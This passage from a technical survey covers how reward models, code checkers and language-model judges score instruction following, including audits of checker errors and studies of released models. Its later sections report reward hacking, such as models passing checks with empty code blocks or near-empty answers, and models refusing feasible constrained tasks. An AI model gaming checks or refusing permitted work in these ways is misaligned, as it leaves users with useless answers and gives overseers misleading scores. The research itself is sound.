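Companies often give an assistant a document of rules, some of which apply only at certain points in a conversation. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested scorers on 318 simulated customer-service dialogues for an airline, a healthcare company and an insurer. The dialogues average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. To create a violation with a known label, the researchers secretly changed a rule in the assistant's instructions and had it follow the altered version. They kept only alterations that an automated judge had failed to detect, so the violations are harder to spot than typical ones. On a sample of 100, that judge's verdicts matched a human expert's 84% of the time.

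Four scalar reward models scored each turn, and the researchers counted turns scoring above zero as compliant and those scoring below zero as violations. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B passed 87–89% of the compliant turns but caught only about a third of the violations. A small InternLM2 reward model caught 90–96% of the violations but wrongly flagged at least three-quarters of the compliant turns.

The zero threshold explains much of this contrast. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score would change the results. Averaging each model's accuracy on compliant and violating turns reduces the threshold's influence but does not remove it. These averages range from 55% to 72% across models and industries, compared with 50% for guessing. Yang and colleagues describe the models' input as the conversation up to the turn being scored, without mentioning the rule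 document. If the input left out the rules, the models could only have scored turns by whether they looked odd.

General language models, which were given the rules, did much better. Gemini 3 Pro caught between 91% and 95% of the violations and GPT-5 between 78% and 84%. But Gemini judged every turn correctly, including which rule applied, in only 49% to 57% of conversations. When GPT-5 missed a violation, it had usually matched the turn to the wrong rule. In other cases, it accepted something similar to what the rule required. For example, one airline rule required the assistant to transfer any caller with a damaged wheelchair to a human agent or a claims workflow. The assistant took the claim itself, and GPT-5 counted that as compliance.

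The ordinary Qwen3-8B caught 26% to 32% of violations of this kind, while a version trained on 1,400 airline examples caught 87% to 89% in all three industries. The same automated process produced the training examples and the test violations, so the trained version could catch a smaller share of naturally occurring ones. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to check an AI agent's actions against policies of up to 100 rules. Its accuracy was 89% on their own test set and 72% on DynaBench, another benchmark.

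Different judges apply different standards to broader rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not oversights.

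*BMMS* (2026) found that GPT-4o broke firm rules in its own specification on 9, 14 or 17 of 40 test prompts, depending on which of three judges checked its responses. Judges can also make the opposite error from those in *IF-RewardBench*, flagging violations that did not occur. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge checking AI agents against four policies flagged 77% of 207 cases, and its agreement with two human annotators was near chance. If such a judge's verdicts were used as a reward, they would mostly penalize compliant behavior.

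### From ranking to selection

Wen and colleagues also checked whether scorers that do better on their benchmark choose better responses. They took 300 new instructions from a chat service and had one of the 16 models write eight responses to each. Fifteen scorers, including three reward models, each picked the response they rated best. Annotators had labeled every response by the usual procedure, so the share of constraints each pick met was known.

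*IF-RewardBench* predicted the best-of-8 results well. Judging by the published scores, its overall test ordered 96 of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 scorers the same way as those results, compared with 84 for Precise IF and 83 for Peng et al.'s pair test. Some of this advantage may come from the shared labeling procedure and the similar mix of instructions. Many of the scorers also had nearly identical best-of-8 results, so their exact order means little.

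The models differed much less in the share of constraints their chosen responses met than in how well their rankings correlated with the labels. The responses chosen by GPT-5-mini met 85.7% of their constraints, and those chosen by Gemini-3-Flash met 85.4%. Among the reward models, the figure was 81.7% for Skywork, 80.4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 79.8% for InternLM2-20B-Reward. The study gives no figure for choosing at random, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose overall rankings had zero correlation with the labels, reached 79.6%. If random choice would score about the same, best-of-8 selection with the Skywork model gains about two percentage points over it, or one extra constraint met for every ten responses with five constraints each. The other two reward models gain less than one point.

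## How accurate program checkers and language-model judges are

Many of the labels in the tests above come from code, and some developers skip the reward model and train policies directly on verdicts from code or a language-model judge. A wrong verdict can therefore mislabel a preference pair, distort a reward model's test score, or reward a policy for breaking a rule.

### How IFEval and IFBench check a response

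IFEval stores each prompt with the names of one or more checking functions and the values they need, so its programs don't have to interpret the prompt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog post of at least 400 words, which IFEval stores with the relation "at least" and the number 400. The word-count function compares the response with those values and returns a pass or a fail. If someone entered a value incorrectly, the function enforces the wrong rule.

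Strict scoring runs the function on the response as written. Loose scoring, as Zhou and colleagues define it, runs the function on eight versions of the response, one for each combination of the three optional removals described earlier, and the response passes if any version does. The choice of scoring matters when comparing models with similar scores. In the *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), GPT-4o scored 83.7% under strict scoring and 88.4% under loose scoring, a difference of about 25 prompts.

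Policies can overfit to IFEval's 25 constraint types, so Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench from 58 others, across 300 prompts. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* notes that each type has its own verification function. The code works in the same way as IFEval's, but the constraints are less familiar to policies. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% on IFEval and 27% on IFBench. It also notes that both benchmarks check the whole response, so neither can test a request to write only one section in French.

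In outline, a word limit and a ban on certain words look like this:

```
function within_limit(response, limit):
    words = split response at spaces and line breaks
    if number of words <= limit: return 1
    otherwise: return 0

function avoids_words(response, forbidden):
    for each word in forbidden:
        if word occurs in response as a whole word, ignoring case:
            return 0
    return 1
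```

### Where the code goes wrong

A program that splits text at spaces counts the French *l'eau* ("the water") as one word, while one that splits at punctuation counts it as two. Splitting at spaces also counts any punctuation mark that stands alone as a word. If the bread assistant begins each of its three bullets with a hyphen and a space, the hyphens count as three words, and a 78-word answer fails the limit of 80. French typography puts a space before a colon or a question mark, so these marks can also add to the count.

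A program checking for a banned word has to match whole words, because "every" contains "very". But whole-word matching misses inflected forms, such as "bakes" when the user has banned "bake". In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain other words or their related forms. They gave the models 194 Italian cards and searched the descriptions for words with the same stem or dictionary form as a forbidden word. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, when allowed to reason, complied on 97.4% of the cards. Its remaining forbidden-word violations were all related forms, so a search for the exact words would have found none of them.

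Stemming can also match words with different meanings. A widely used English stemmer reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers", so a ban on one would also ban the other. Someone also has to decide whether the user meant to ban related forms.

Code blocks cause errors because their markers are part of the text. Models often wrap code or JSON in lines of three backticks, and an early version of a checker in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) wrongly counted such a line as a short title. The word-limit function above would also count every item in a code sample, although a user who wants an 80-word explanation with a script probably means only the explanation. IFEval's JSON prompts allow the backticks, but *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) required the entire output to be valid JSON. With the plainest wording, six models passed only 13%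 of the time. The failures were all outputs that a JSON parser could not read, and backticks alone would be enough to make an output unreadable.

An introductory line can break a rule that the answer itself follows. The line "Voici une réponse en moins de 80 mots :" ("Here is an answer in under 80 words:") adds nine words when the code splits at spaces, which puts a 75-word answer over the limit. If the line says that the answer will avoid the word "very", it uses the banned word. For a JSON request, strict scoring allows no text outside the JSON, as *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) explains. Loose scoring avoids all of these failures by dropping the first line, but it risks the wrongful passes described earlier.

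A few IFEval prompts require a quotation. In one, the model must repeat the request word for word and avoid commas, but the request contains commas, so no response can satisfy both instructions.

### Audits of the checkers

Dong and colleagues corrected the flawed IFEval prompts they found through manual review and community feedback. Their list has 49 entries, or 9% of the benchmark, but most of these flaws would rarely change a verdict. In 29 cases, the prompt asked for all capitals or all lowercase, and the checker also required English, which the prompt had not mentioned. This would not affect an answer written in English. Eleven prompts, or 2% of the benchmark, had serious flaws. Five had stored values that contradicted the text, and six had incompatible rules. One of the five asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the checker required fewer than six.

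Other audits look for errors beyond flawed prompts by comparing individual verdicts with a person's. For *CAPITU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark in the style of IFEval, an annotator rechecked 100 verdicts without seeing what the code had decided, and agreed with it on 92. In the other eight, the code had failed a response that the annotator accepted, so about one in six of its 47 fail verdicts was wrong. Five of the eight came from a bullet-list checker that required a minimum number of items, which the responses had not reached. The annotator overturned none of the 53 passes, though a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of 5%.

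The audit in *Logical AI OS* (2026) found that the program checker made far more errors on rules about structure, such as the number of items or a word in the title. It was largely reliable on length and forbidden characters. Two AI auditors assessed 214 of the checker's verdicts and agreed with each other on 87% of them. The checker had reported 94 violations of structural rules, and the first auditor judged 30 to be correct, 49 to be measurement errors, and 15 to rest on a misreading of the prompt. The measurement errors included failing to recognize numbered lists as lists or a first line as a title. A sample of 60 verdicts in which the checker reported no violation contained no measurement errors.

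Careful testing can lower the error rate. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* compared the verdicts of 19 checkers with labels that people had assigned without seeing those verdicts, using 15 to 31 responses per checker. After the title bug was fixed, 18 of the checkers matched the labels. The other, which checked for at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of 15 responses.

In all three audits, the confirmed errors were compliant responses marked as failures. A checker usually looks for one expected form, such as a hyphen at the start of each bullet, and rejects other reasonable forms. Benchmarks that use these checkers therefore tend to understate compliance, and a policy trained on the verdicts may learn the forms that the code recognizes. Checks on complete agent tasks tend to make the opposite error and pass incorrect work. *Veritas* (2026) examined 106 programming tasks and found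 36 whose checks gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed. The constraint audits used ordinary responses, so they would not have revealed loopholes that a policy might find in training.

Language models can help find such faults before anyone uses a checker. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each prompt with its checking code and asked it to identify mismatches. It flagged 898 of 900 deliberately flawed cases. But they had refined their instructions on those same cases, and they accepted false alarms in order to miss few faults.

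### The same rule in different words

Even a correct checker can give misleading results about a policy if the benchmark words each rule in only one way. Zhan and colleagues worded an exact word-count requirement in several ways and scored every response with the same code. They used 100 short tasks and collected three responses from each model for every wording.

Across 11 models, compliance was 49.2% for "Answer using exactly N words" and 18.7% for "Use no word count except N". Of the model pairs with a clear order, 24.1% ranked in the opposite order when the wording changed. Unclear wording does not fully explain such differences. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet the models complied with it 12 percentage points less often than with the plain version.

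The wording of positive instructions also affects compliance. In a separate comparison of nine models, compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when a positive instruction put the number at the end of the sentence. The effect was smaller for a range of 8 to 12 words, where the least effective wording lowered compliance from 89.4% to 80.6%. For JSON, the wording with "avoid" produced the highest compliance.

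Dong and colleagues separated the effect of changing a prompt from ordinary randomness. Llama-3.3-70B passed 92.1% of IFEval prompts on a single attempt and 85.6% on all ten of ten repeated attempts. When tested on ten related prompts instead, which rephrased the request, changed its details or added another constraint, it passed all ten in only 71.0% of cases.

These are failures of the policy, and the checker's results may all be correct. But they show that a training set with one phrase per constraint, like the one with reversed length labels, could teach a model to respond to the phrase rather than the constraint. A developer can vary how the constraint is worded in such pairs without extra labeling work, since the same code labels every version.

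### Checkers written on demand

A fixed library covers only the types of constraint that someone has programmed. RewardAgent, by Peng and colleagues, has a language model write new checkers for each request. The model first determines whether the request contains constraints that need checking. If so, it lists the explicit ones and assigns a separate checker to each. A request for a summary of at least 300 words with no commas and three highlighted sections gets three checkers.

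The model then writes a Python function for each constraint. If the code crashes, the system sends the code and the error message back to the model for repair. The system adds the average of the results, each 0 or 1, to the reward model's score. The repair step catches only code that fails to run, so it would miss a function that counts characters when it should count words.

Peng et al. did not measure which step fails most often, but one of their experiments gives some indication for the first step, deciding which checks to run. Using GPT-4o mini, RewardAgent chose the compliant response in 75.5% of the pairs in their test. Sending every pair straight to the constraint checker raised accuracy to 77.5%, so errors in the first step lowered accuracy by about two points. Replacing the constraint checker with a single score from GPT-4o mini lowered accuracy to 60.4%, so most of the benefit came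 from extracting the constraints and running code.

Writing the checker code seems to be the easier part when the constraint is already isolated. For *VerIF*, Peng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write checkers for length, format and keyword constraints in a dataset of 22,000 instructions. They inspected the code by hand and found "nearly no errors". The team had the constraints as separate items before combining them with the instructions.

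Generated code did much worse on Peng et al.'s pair test, where the constraints are blended into the request. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code alone identified the better response 60.6% of the time. This difference suggests that extracting the constraints is the weakest step, though errors in the test's labels may also contribute to the low score.

### Judging a checklist

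A program can't check whether an answer suits a beginner or explains why dough has to rest, so a language model judges such constraints as items on a checklist. One item might be whether the response explains what happens to the gluten, and another whether the tone is friendly. The reward can be the share of items passed, or 1 only if all of them pass.

Goldstein and colleagues validated a judge of this kind for LIFT-Bench, a benchmark in which models draft documents from an outline and each constraint applies to a particular section. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, receives one criterion, a short description of the section's purpose, and only the text to which the criterion applies. It scores the text from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as a pass.

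People labeled 305 of these cases and found that the constraint was followed in 227 and violated in 78. The judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on the two groups, was 0.73. A judge that marked every constraint as followed would score 0.43.

| Judge | Text shown | Violations caught | Followed constraints wrongly flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant passage | 33 of 78 (42%) | 6 of 227 (3%) | 0.730 |
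| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 10 of 78 (13%) | 3 of 227 (1%) | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-32B | Relevant passage | 48 of 78 (62%) | 72 of 227 (32%) | 0.619 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant passage | 49 of 78 (63%) | 96 of 227 (42%) | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 4 of 78 (5%) | 22 of 227 (10%) | 0.444 |

The judge missed more than half of the violations despite an F1 of 0.73. When shown the whole document and the full list of constraints, it accepted almost everything. The Qwen judges caught more violations when shown the relevant passage, but only by flagging a large share of acceptable work. The researchers balanced the sample between cases that the Qwen2.5-32B judge had passed and failed, so the rates in ordinary use may differ. They also did not tune the pass mark, and requiring a 5 might catch more violations but cause more false alarms.

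*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial judges on 653 constraints from 141 instructions. People had labeled 555 constraints as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as not met. Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but a judge that always answered "met" would score 85.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the best macro-F1 over the three labels, 0.637. The third label makes the task harder, so this score is not directly comparable with the 0.73 for LIFT-Bench. Judges often counted partly met constraints as fully met.

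Raw agreement with people can be misleading for the same reason. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.82 between a GPT-4o-mini judge and one of two experts on 250 responses, compared with 0.94 between the experts. A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of violation. *SEQUOR* (2026) chose its judge by testing on model-written answers, one meant to satisfy each constraint and another meant to break it. Deliberate violations are probably easier to notice than accidental ones, so a judge could do well on that test and still miss an answer that slips into the wrong tone halfway through.

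A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times per input with random sampling, between 3% and 35% of constraints received more than one verdict, depending on the judge. Reasoning improved macro-F1 for every judge they tested with and without it, but it raised the share of constraints with inconsistent verdicts from 3% to 14% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Veritas* found a similar problem in a benchmark for AI agents, where a shared judge changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

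Goldstein and colleagues expect that training a judge would help more than further changes to its prompt, but they did not test a trained judge. Training improved the judge of customer-service dialogues described above, which then caught almost 90% of one kind of violation. A judge for open-ended checklists might improve less.

### What judge errors do to a reward

Suppose responses violate 25% of their constraints, and a judge catches 40% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of followed constraints. These rates are close to those of the Gemma judge. Among 1,000 constraints, 250 are violated and 750 followed, so the judge flags 100 violations and 37.5 followed constraints on average. The share of its flags that are right is

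$$\frac{100}{100+37.5} \approx 73\%$$

The judge is fairly trustworthy when it flags a violation, but its passes add little information. Responses follow 75% of all constraints and 83% of those the judge passes.

Now take a response with five constraints, one of them violated. It passes the whole checklist if the judge misses the violation and doesn't flag any of the other four. If the judge's errors are independent, the probability is

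$$0.6 \times 0.95^4 \approx 49\%$$

A response that follows all five constraints has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing the check. If half of a policy's responses are fully compliant, 61% of the responses that pass will be fully compliant.

Using the share of constraints passed as the reward has a similar problem. The compliant response scores 0.95 on average and the noncompliant one 0.88, whereas perfect verdicts would give 1 and 0.8. A single score typically varies by 0.10 to 0.13 around its average, which is more than the 0.07 gap. Averaged over many responses, the reward still moves the policy toward compliance, but individual comparisons are often wrong. If the judge misses the same kind of violation every time, averaging doesn't help with that constraint because the errors are not independent.

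The flags also become less reliable as the policy improves. If only 5% of constraints are violated and the judge's error rates stay the same, it correctly flags 20 violations and wrongly flags 47.5 followed constraints per 1,000 constraints, so only about 30% of its flags are right.

### Which checker suits which constraint

Code is a better choice than a language-model judge for checking word counts, forbidden words, letter case and punctuation. *VerIF* (Peng and colleagues) compares code with a judge, QwQ-32B, on Peng et al.'s pair test. On pairs that differed only in hard constraints, code was right 60.6% of the time and the judge 31.5%. The judge was weakest on keywords and length. Accuracy can fall below 50% because the two responses often receive the same verdict, which the test presumably counts as an error. To make the code's verdicts reproducible, developers should fix the rules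 for counting and matching in advance, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. A ban that covers related forms of a word also needs a stemmer or dictionary lookup.

Code can also check structure, such as bullets, titles and sections, but only if it recognizes the different ways models write them. The audits found checking errors almost entirely among responses marked as failures, so a developer could find most of the faults by rechecking a sample of those responses by hand. Language rules need some tolerance for foreign words. Three IFEval prompts required a response in a single language, such as Swahili, but also required English keywords, so Dong and colleagues relaxed them to ask for a response mainly in that language.

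Checking tone, style and content requires a language-model judge, even though it makes errors. On pairs that differed only in soft constraints, QwQ-32B was right 48.1% of the time, compared with 13.2% for code. Using code for the hard constraints and the judge for the soft ones gave 58.1% accuracy over the whole test, compared with 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for the judge alone. The LIFT-Bench results support giving the judge one criterion at a time, with only the relevant passage.

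Some constraints need both a program checker and a language-model judge. If the bread assistant's system prompt required a warning of at most 20 words whenever an answer mentions nuts, a judge could find the warning and code could count its words.

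## What released models do with constraints

Benchmarks can also measure how well released models obey constraints, but the results are only indirect evidence about the reward models used to train them. A model might exceed an 80-word limit because the reward in training did not penalize long answers, because the training data contained few word limits, or because the model cannot keep count while it writes. A single compliance score is consistent with all three explanations. Comparing the same model with and without a constraint, or before and after one stage of training, is more informative.

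### One section or the whole response

LIFT-Bench, the document-drafting benchmark from Goldstein and colleagues, varies how much of the response a constraint covers. In eight of its ten task sets, the model receives a topic and an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. For example, the section on the history of the ice hockey world championships might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The other two sets have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole response, as in IFEval.

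Code checks the section headings, language, letter case, number of emojis and use of keywords. A language-model judge checks the rest, including the points each section must cover. The score is a weighted share of constraints met, so a score of 0.71 does not mean that 71% of responses met every constraint. Goldstein and colleagues ran 17 models, all released in 2025 or 2026, eight times on each of the 784 tasks. The table shows results for ten of the models.

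| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Sixteen of the 17 models scored lower when constraints applied to the whole response, even though those tasks have at most ten constraints and the others have up to 80. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, the gap remained significant for every model but one. Having many constraints in one section does not explain the gap either. In the densest sets, a single section can have eight constraints, yet GPT-5.5 averaged 0.93 on short documents and 0.91 on long ones.

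Constraints on the whole response are probably harder partly because they have to hold in every paragraph. But prompts with an outline list the constraints as bullets for each section, while prompts without one state them in running prose, so the benchmark can't show how much of the difficulty comes from a constraint's scope and how much from its presentation. The bread assistant's constraints all cover the whole response, so the right-hand column is the better guide to how the assistant would behave.

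GPT-5 nano was the exception because its score fell so much as constraints were added. On short documents, it fell from 0.71 with the fewest constraints to 0.47 with the most. Even when the number of constraints on a section stayed the same, GPT-5 nano's score on that section fell by 5.5% with each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere in the document. GPT-5.5's score fell by 1.5% and Kimi K3's by 0.4%. Small models probably violate many constraints because of limited ability, whatever reward trained them. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-5.5, which meets the same kinds of constraint section by section.

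Strong models also fail on different constraints. On requests for code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98, while three other leading models with similar averages scored between 0.73 and 0.83. This gap looks more like a difference in training than a limit common to all language models.

### Many constraints at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, varied the number of constraints from one to 12 and used code for every check. The 36 types range from ordinary ones, such as a forbidden word or a number of bullet points, to puzzles such as sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. A program rejected combinations that no response could satisfy. Across 15 models, the share of individual constraints met with k constraints in the prompt was close to

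$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint reduced the average pass rate by about 8% of its previous value, and the chance of meeting every constraint fell much faster. With eight constraints, models met 40.7% of the constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models, first dropped below 50% full compliance at seven constraints, while twelve of the models did so at three or fewer.

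Vasileva found that failures within a response were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 between pairs of constraints. If they were fully independent, the chance of meeting all k constraints would be the individual pass rate raised to the power k. When given six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them on average. Full independence would then give 40% full compliance, but GPT-5.5 achieved at least 50%, so failures cluster somewhat. One cause is that several constraints can depend on the same feature. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences may break two or three rules at once.

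The decline differed by type of constraint. Models obeyed a forbidden-word rule 98% of the time when it was the only constraint, and 87% of the time when there were eight or more. They produced the required number of bullet points 99% of the time when that was the only constraint, but averaged 67% over all prompts that included it. For the required number of sentences, the figures were 100% and 54%. Pass rates fell from their initial level about twice as fast for constraints on structure as for constraints on wording. This suggests that, given a long list of rules, the bread assistant is more likely to obey its ban on "very" than to write its three bullet points.

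Some of the failures come from output limits rather than disobedience. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its reasoning had been using up the tokens needed for the answer. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of full compliance fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

Vasileva also gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. The resulting success rate is the most that best-of-5 selection could achieve, even with a perfect reward model. The largest gains were 22 to 24 percentage points, less than half of the 51 to 54 points that independent attempts would have produced. The attempts were nearly always worded differently, but they tended to fail on the same prompts, where a better reward model would have no compliant response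 to select.

The same gap between individual and full compliance appears on video tasks. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested ten models on instructions about short videos and checked their answers with code and a judge. GPT-5.4 met 87% of constraints but met all of them in only 52% of instructions. In three-quarters of its failures, it missed just one constraint. The remaining failures of strong policies are thus largely near misses, which reward models had the most trouble detecting on Peng et al.'s pair test.

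### Forbidden letters and words

A model can fail a check without having ignored the rule. Vasileva sorted all 5,267 failures on one constraint, a ban on using a particular letter.

| What the response did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used the letter in the answer itself | 4,022 | 76% |
| Declined the request and used the letter while explaining why | 989 | 19% |
| Used the letter while restating the rule | 210 | 4% |
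| Failed only because of how the check handled capital and small letters | 46 | 1% |

The mix of refusals and real violations varies widely between developers. Of GPT-5.4 Pro's 431 failures, 397 were refusals and 34 were real violations, while all 485 of Llama 3.1 70B's failures were real violations. Three OpenAI models produced 890 of the 989 refusals. A refusal is still a failure for the user, since the task was possible, but it needs a different remedy. A heavier penalty for using the forbidden letter would not help a model that already declines, and might make it decline more often.

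Bans on whole words are easier to follow, unless the forbidden word is the obvious answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested that case on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that call for one word, such as a question about the capital of France with a ban on "Paris". Rana measured the probability that the model would give the word without the ban, then added the ban and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The model broke the ban in 5% of answers when the initial probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher.

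Rana found that most failures to avoid a banned word happened because the ban lowered the word's probability too little. Among prompts where the word's initial probability was at least 0.8, the ban lowered it by 0.90 on average when the model obeyed, but by only 0.19 when it failed. Some difference is unavoidable, because a failure by definition leaves the word with a high probability, but Rana also traced the effect to the network's later layers. Copying internal activations from the prompt without the ban into the prompt with it changed the word's probability only if the activations came from those layers. Rana found limited support for the popular explanation that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, and in 13% of those where it did not.

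These prompts are an extreme test, since obeying the ban means giving up the correct answer. A baking answer can easily avoid "very", so the 5% figure is more relevant to the bread assistant. The study covers one fairly small model from 2024, and stronger models may suppress words more reliably.

In the Taboo experiments from Candussio and colleagues, models must write more than a single word. When two models described the target word without seeing the list of forbidden words, only 25% to 34% of their descriptions complied with the rules. When the prompt included the list, Gemma 3 4B complied on 91.2% of the cards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied on 72.2% with its reasoning turned off, compared with the 97.4% reported earlier with reasoning on. The weights were the same in both cases, so a violation may mean that the model had no chance to check its wording, rather than that training failed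 to teach the rule.

Candussio and colleagues also tried blocking the forbidden words while Gemma was writing, which makes them nearly impossible to produce. The target words were easier to guess from these descriptions than from those written under an instruction to avoid the forbidden words. A second copy of Gemma had the target word among its ten most likely guesses for 33 of the 194 cards with blocking, compared with 22 with the instruction. With gpt-oss-20b as the guesser, the figures were 17 and 7. The numbers are small, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that a model told to avoid certain words writes more cautiously and conveys less.

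### Obedience at the expense of the answer

A response can pass a checker without being useful. In Vasileva's study, one constraint required a certain number of code blocks in a short essay. Of the responses that passed, 82% contained empty blocks, and for GPT-5.5 the figure was 100%. Empty blocks do little harm in an essay on renewable energy, which has little need for code, but a model can also use the same shortcut in place of an answer.

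Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, looked for such cases among leading models on IFBench. Programs measured constraint satisfaction, and three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request. The researchers averaged the judges' scores and also had models answer the requests without the constraints.

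Every model in the comparison answered well without constraints and worse with them, and the models that satisfied constraints most often tended to lose the most quality. On one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer without constraints was a substantial explanation that scored 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, its entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program passed this answer, but the judges gave it 2.00.

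Following constraints can be expected to lower quality somewhat. An answer with an emoji after every sentence may read worse however well the model writes it, and a model that ignores the emoji rule avoids this problem. Models that satisfy more constraints could therefore produce worse answers even if none of them took shortcuts. The five-numbers example is harder to explain this way, because an explanation can contain five numbers and still explain something. IFBench's standard score would not show the difference, and Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, uses only that score to assess instruction following.

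Benchmarks with broader criteria leave less room for this. AdvancedIF uses expert-written criteria that cover the substance of an answer as well as its form. Yoon and colleagues found that, without reasoning, the released Qwen3-4B met 70% of criteria on the benchmark's complex single-turn requests and met every criterion in 31% of responses. With reasoning, these figures were 78% and 41%.

Models lose quality under much simpler rules too. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 40 questions with and without bans on things like commas, colons, bullet points or the word "the". A judge rated the two answers side by side for how thoroughly each covered the topic. Ratings fell by 17% for Mistral-7B, 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, 31% for GPT-4o-mini, 35% for Llama-3.3-70B and 48% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The loss therefore also affects large and closed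 models, although all seven are older than the leading models in Yoon and colleagues' study.

Shorter answers are not necessarily worse, so the researchers also listed the factual claims in a sample of unconstrained answers and found that only half of them appeared in the constrained versions. Ten people with scientific or technical training confirmed the loss without knowing which answers were constrained. Their ratings of coverage, correctness and helpfulness fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as their ratings of readability and conciseness.

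Ordinary business rules had similar effects. Telling Qwen-2.5-7B to leave out opening pleasantries such as "Certainly!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113 and lowered the thoroughness rating by 40%, even though the instruction doesn't limit the substance of the answer.

In most cases, the models could write a full answer under a ban, at least in two steps, but did not do so when they saw the question and the ban together. For a smaller set of questions, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had three models answer freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". The rewrites kept 96% of the original length for Llama, 91% for Mistral and 59% for Qwen. When the ban was in the prompt from the start, the figures were 49%, 52% and 13%.

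The loss is easy to miss when a judge sees one answer at a time. On the Llama-3.1-8B answers, the same judge reported an average quality drop of 3.5% when it rated each answer alone and 23% when it saw both. The constrained answers were accurate and well written, so how much they left out was clear only in comparison. A scalar reward model also scores each response separately. Its training on pairs may help, but if it overlooks the same omissions, it could score a thin, compliant answer nearly as high as a full one. Yoon and colleagues' judges also rated answers one at a time, so their scores may understate the milder losses.

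### Comparing checkpoints of the same model

Leading models differ in size, training data and much else, so a comparison between them can't identify what causes a loss of quality. Matched checkpoints, which are saved versions of one model from before and after a stage of training, remove most of these differences. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models with their base models. The table shows how much adding the bans changed the ratings for thoroughness.

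| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8% | −26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +7% | −48% |
| Mistral-7B | −11% | −17% |

Size and architecture can't explain these differences, because they are the same within each row. The base models' scores did have less room to fall, since their unconstrained answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned versions. But the Qwen base model's constrained answers were better on average than its unconstrained ones, which a lower starting point can't fully explain. Something in instruction tuning makes the models fragile under constraints. That tuning can include training on example answers as well as preference training, and the comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

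Yoon and colleagues compare models across a narrower stage. OLMo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases checkpoints from several points in training. Three OLMo 3 models are available both after DPO and after later reinforcement learning, in which programs checked constraints on some tasks. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but gave lower-quality answers. Its answers also had a lower probability under the DPO checkpoint when the constraint was removed from the request, meaning they were further from how that model would have answered the question alone.

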